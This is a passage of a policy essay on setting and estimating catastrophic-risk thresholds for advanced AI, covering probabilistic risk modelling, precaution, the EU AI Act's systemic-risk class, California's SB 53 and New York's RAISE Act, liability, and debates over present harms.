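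A limit for catastrophes has to cover more than the risk to each person. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, a single person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. If each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants had a one in a million chance of dying from AI each year, about 450 deaths a year would be expected. That average could come from 450 accidents a year that each kill one person, or from a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 4.5 million people, and a limit on individual risk would allow both or neither.

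The limit also has to cover all models together. If 50 models each independently have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5 per cent a year, or nearly 5 per cent over a decade.

Many developers instead measure marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each of 20 successive models is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but the last model is almost seven times as risky as the original baseline.

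Governments would be responsible for setting the figures. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI specified the pre-emption of other laws much more fully than the measurement methods and thresholds. Somebody also has to check the figures. According to the International Center for Future Generations, government and other outside bodies repeatedly inspect industries with mature risk thresholds, whereas AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. The systemic-risk class has changed this in the EU by giving the Commission power to examine models, but the companies still choose their own limits.

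### Calculating what has never happened

Nuclear engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets its limit without waiting 10,000 years, by dividing an accident into smaller failures that they can observe. If a cooling pump has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a year, and its backup has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, both will fail about once in a million years. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use this method on a large scale.

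This is true only if the failures are independent. If one pump failure in 100 comes from a flood that also disables the backup, both pumps will fail about once in 100,000 years, roughly ten times as often.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why the method fits advanced AI poorly. Engineers can list a reactor's parts and largely foresee its failures, but AI systems work in open-ended settings, their abilities can change quickly, and the harm also depends on how attackers and defenders react to one another. Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of adapting the method, which they discussed with 22 experts at a workshop.

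The first approach begins with scenarios. For a cyberattack, analysts choose a type of attacker, a target and a method, and divide the attack into steps. They estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. They then estimate how much AI would change each figure, and run many simulations to produce a range of yearly losses.

The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors affect others. This makes it easier to include defences and to update the result with new evidence. However, standard networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot easily show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

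Both methods face the problem of the flooded pumps, because the steps they treat separately might depend on each other. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each step 10 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, one attack in 100,000 succeeds. But perhaps one attacker in ten succeeds at every step and the others fail at every step. The success rate for each step would still be 10 per cent, but one attack in ten would succeed. Five steps give ten pairs that might be dependent, and ten steps give 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

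The size of the disaster is uncertain too. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The report equates this with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. If the average epidemic killed 100,000 people instead, the same increase in probability would mean only 850 additional expected deaths a year.

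Where records are scarce, analysts start with expert opinion and update it with test results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) considers this the natural approach for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the scenario method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using human experts and language models simulating experts. It finds that AI makes attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets. The estimates are very uncertain, but experts can see exactly which figure they disagree about.

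*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to deal with harms that nobody has imagined. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate group estimates their probability and cost, as an insurance underwriter would. Keeping the groups apart should make it less likely that a vivid story inflates the probability estimate. The paper acknowledges that this method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

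These risk models are useful for finding weak points. If every scenario for a biological attack depends on buying synthetic DNA, screening the buyers is a good idea whatever the estimated risk. They are much less useful for showing that an AI model's risk is below a limit of one in 10,000. The Code of Practice requires companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is. A company can therefore meet the requirement with any of several methods, which may give very different estimates.

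### Precaution, pre-emption and preparedness

Governments also have ways of dealing with dangers they can't calculate. François Ewald, whose work on insurance influenced Dean, later wrote about one of them, precaution. Insurance deals with accidents that are predictable in large numbers and that money can compensate for, while precaution concerns harms that may be irreversible and that science has not yet established. Ewald compared the cautious official to Descartes, who imagined a demon that might be deceiving him about everything. The official likewise has to take mere suspicions seriously and consider the worst case.

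EU law contains a milder version. In the 2002 *Alpharma* case, an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court did not require the institutions to wait for full proof, but it said they could not act on pure conjecture.

Pre-emption goes further and attacks a threat before it has fully formed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US vice-president Dick Cheney reportedly argued that if there was a 1 per cent chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This multiplies the probability of the threat by 100 but makes no similar allowance for the harm of acting on a false alarm.

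The security scholars Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster drew on Foucault and Ewald in their 2007 analysis of the war on terror. They argued that even if dangers like terrorism escape calculation, as Beck held, governments still govern them by other means. Officials refuse to tolerate any risk, plan for the worst case, expect suspects to prove their innocence, and justify this by the prospect of irreversible damage. Suspects may lose their freedom because of something officials only imagine they might do.

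Preparedness assumes that some disasters will happen anyway. Cities hold evacuation exercises and hospitals stockpile medicines. An exercise can show that two hospitals are counting on the same ambulances, even if nobody knows the probability of an epidemic.

The AI Act's systemic-risk class most resembles precaution, because it puts the burden of argument on the model's maker and applies before anyone is hurt. But the EU is more cautious about medicines and genetically modified food, which need official approval before sale. An AI company needs no such approval and assesses its models' risks itself.

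The class involves little pre-emption, since its duties fall on companies that make a known product, not on people whom officials suspect. It includes some preparedness, because companies must report serious incidents and the Commission can order them to withdraw a model. Other EU laws cover most of the work of preparing hospitals and power companies for attacks.

Much of what the class requires is investigation, which fits O'Malley's idea of governing through uncertainty better than it fits any of these three approaches. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that, for now, the main task of regulating frontier AI may be to help society reduce its uncertainty.

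### Fixed harms in California and New York

American states have tried to set numerical thresholds for catastrophe in law. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

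An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the limit at more than 100 people. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, set it at 100 or more people, or $1 billion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, brings some key definitions into line with SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. But New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

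These figures make the laws clearer than the AI Act, which does not specify how many deaths make a risk systemic. They also make the political choice easier to see, since no study could show that the right number was 50 rather than 100. But the laws give a number only for severity, not for probability. Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" specifies whether a one in 10,000 chance is too high, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

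A fixed figure also creates new blind spots. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, California's definition would not count them as a catastrophe because they were not a single incident. Yet it puts an attack that injures 51 people in the same category as one that kills millions.

Some harms at the lower end of the category also have precedents that analysts can study. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, according to an American government estimate, so cyberattacks have already exceeded California's financial limit without advanced AI. The lack of precedents is a much bigger problem for engineered epidemics and loss of control.

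### Does the law do too little about catastrophe?

Many critics think laws of this kind are far too weak for the danger. An opinion piece in The Progressive (2026) argues that California learns of an AI catastrophe after it has happened and that no government body has the power to respond. It calls for legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.

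This objection applies less to the AI Act, because the Commission can order companies to withdraw a model. But it can be hard to withdraw a model in time, and impossible once the developer has published it for anyone to download. A crisis could also be over before officials understood what had gone wrong. In the Northern Rock case, the supervisor reacted slowly even though it had the powers it needed.

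A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would hold frontier developers strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also cancel contracts that pass the cost of liability to the companies using their models. An advantage of liability is that the government does not need to know the probability of a disaster in advance. A company that thinks a disaster is likely has a reason to prevent it, and so does its insurer.

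But liability works worst for the largest losses. If a company worth €20 billion causes €100 billion of damage, it can pay only a fifth, so it has too little reason to avoid the rest. And after the worst disasters, no one can sue. Liability therefore works better alongside duties before release than in place of them.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Other critics think catastrophe already gets too much attention. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities may draw attention away from current hazards. The law firm Goodwin (2025) observes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

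Fry says the risk classes miss both harms that nobody can calculate and harms that researchers have already documented, particularly to marginalised groups. For example, searches for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately showed Black women. No single search result ruins anyone's career, and the AI Act does not classify an ordinary search engine as a high-risk system.

There is some evidence against the claim that concern about AI catastrophe crowds out concern about immediate harms. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI as an existential threat made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about regulators, who have fixed budgets and must take an inspector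 off one task to put them on another.

The AI Act covers both extreme and everyday harms, but its rules for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, while its rules for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. A critic could take this gap as evidence that concern about extreme harms diverts attention from everyday ones. But the legislators originally planned a gap of only one year, and the lack of technical standards explains the delay at least as well. Comparing how many staff the EU and its member states assign to each set of rules would be a better test.

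The claim that talk of catastrophe gives power to AI companies has more support. *Safety Co-Option* argues that without a socially accepted level of risk, developers can adopt speculative thresholds that give only a "veneer of safety". A company that warns of a danger, owns the model that might cause it and runs the tests for it has great influence over what regulators believe. It may also gain if the resulting rules are too expensive for smaller rivals. The danger may still be real even if the company profits from warning about it.

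Independent evidence would reduce that influence. The forecasts about epidemics and the trial with novices came from nonprofits, and the trial's results contradicted what most of the forecasters expected. However, the trial required removing the biological safeguards from some of the models, and outsiders can seldom arrange this for a company's most advanced models without the company's agreement.
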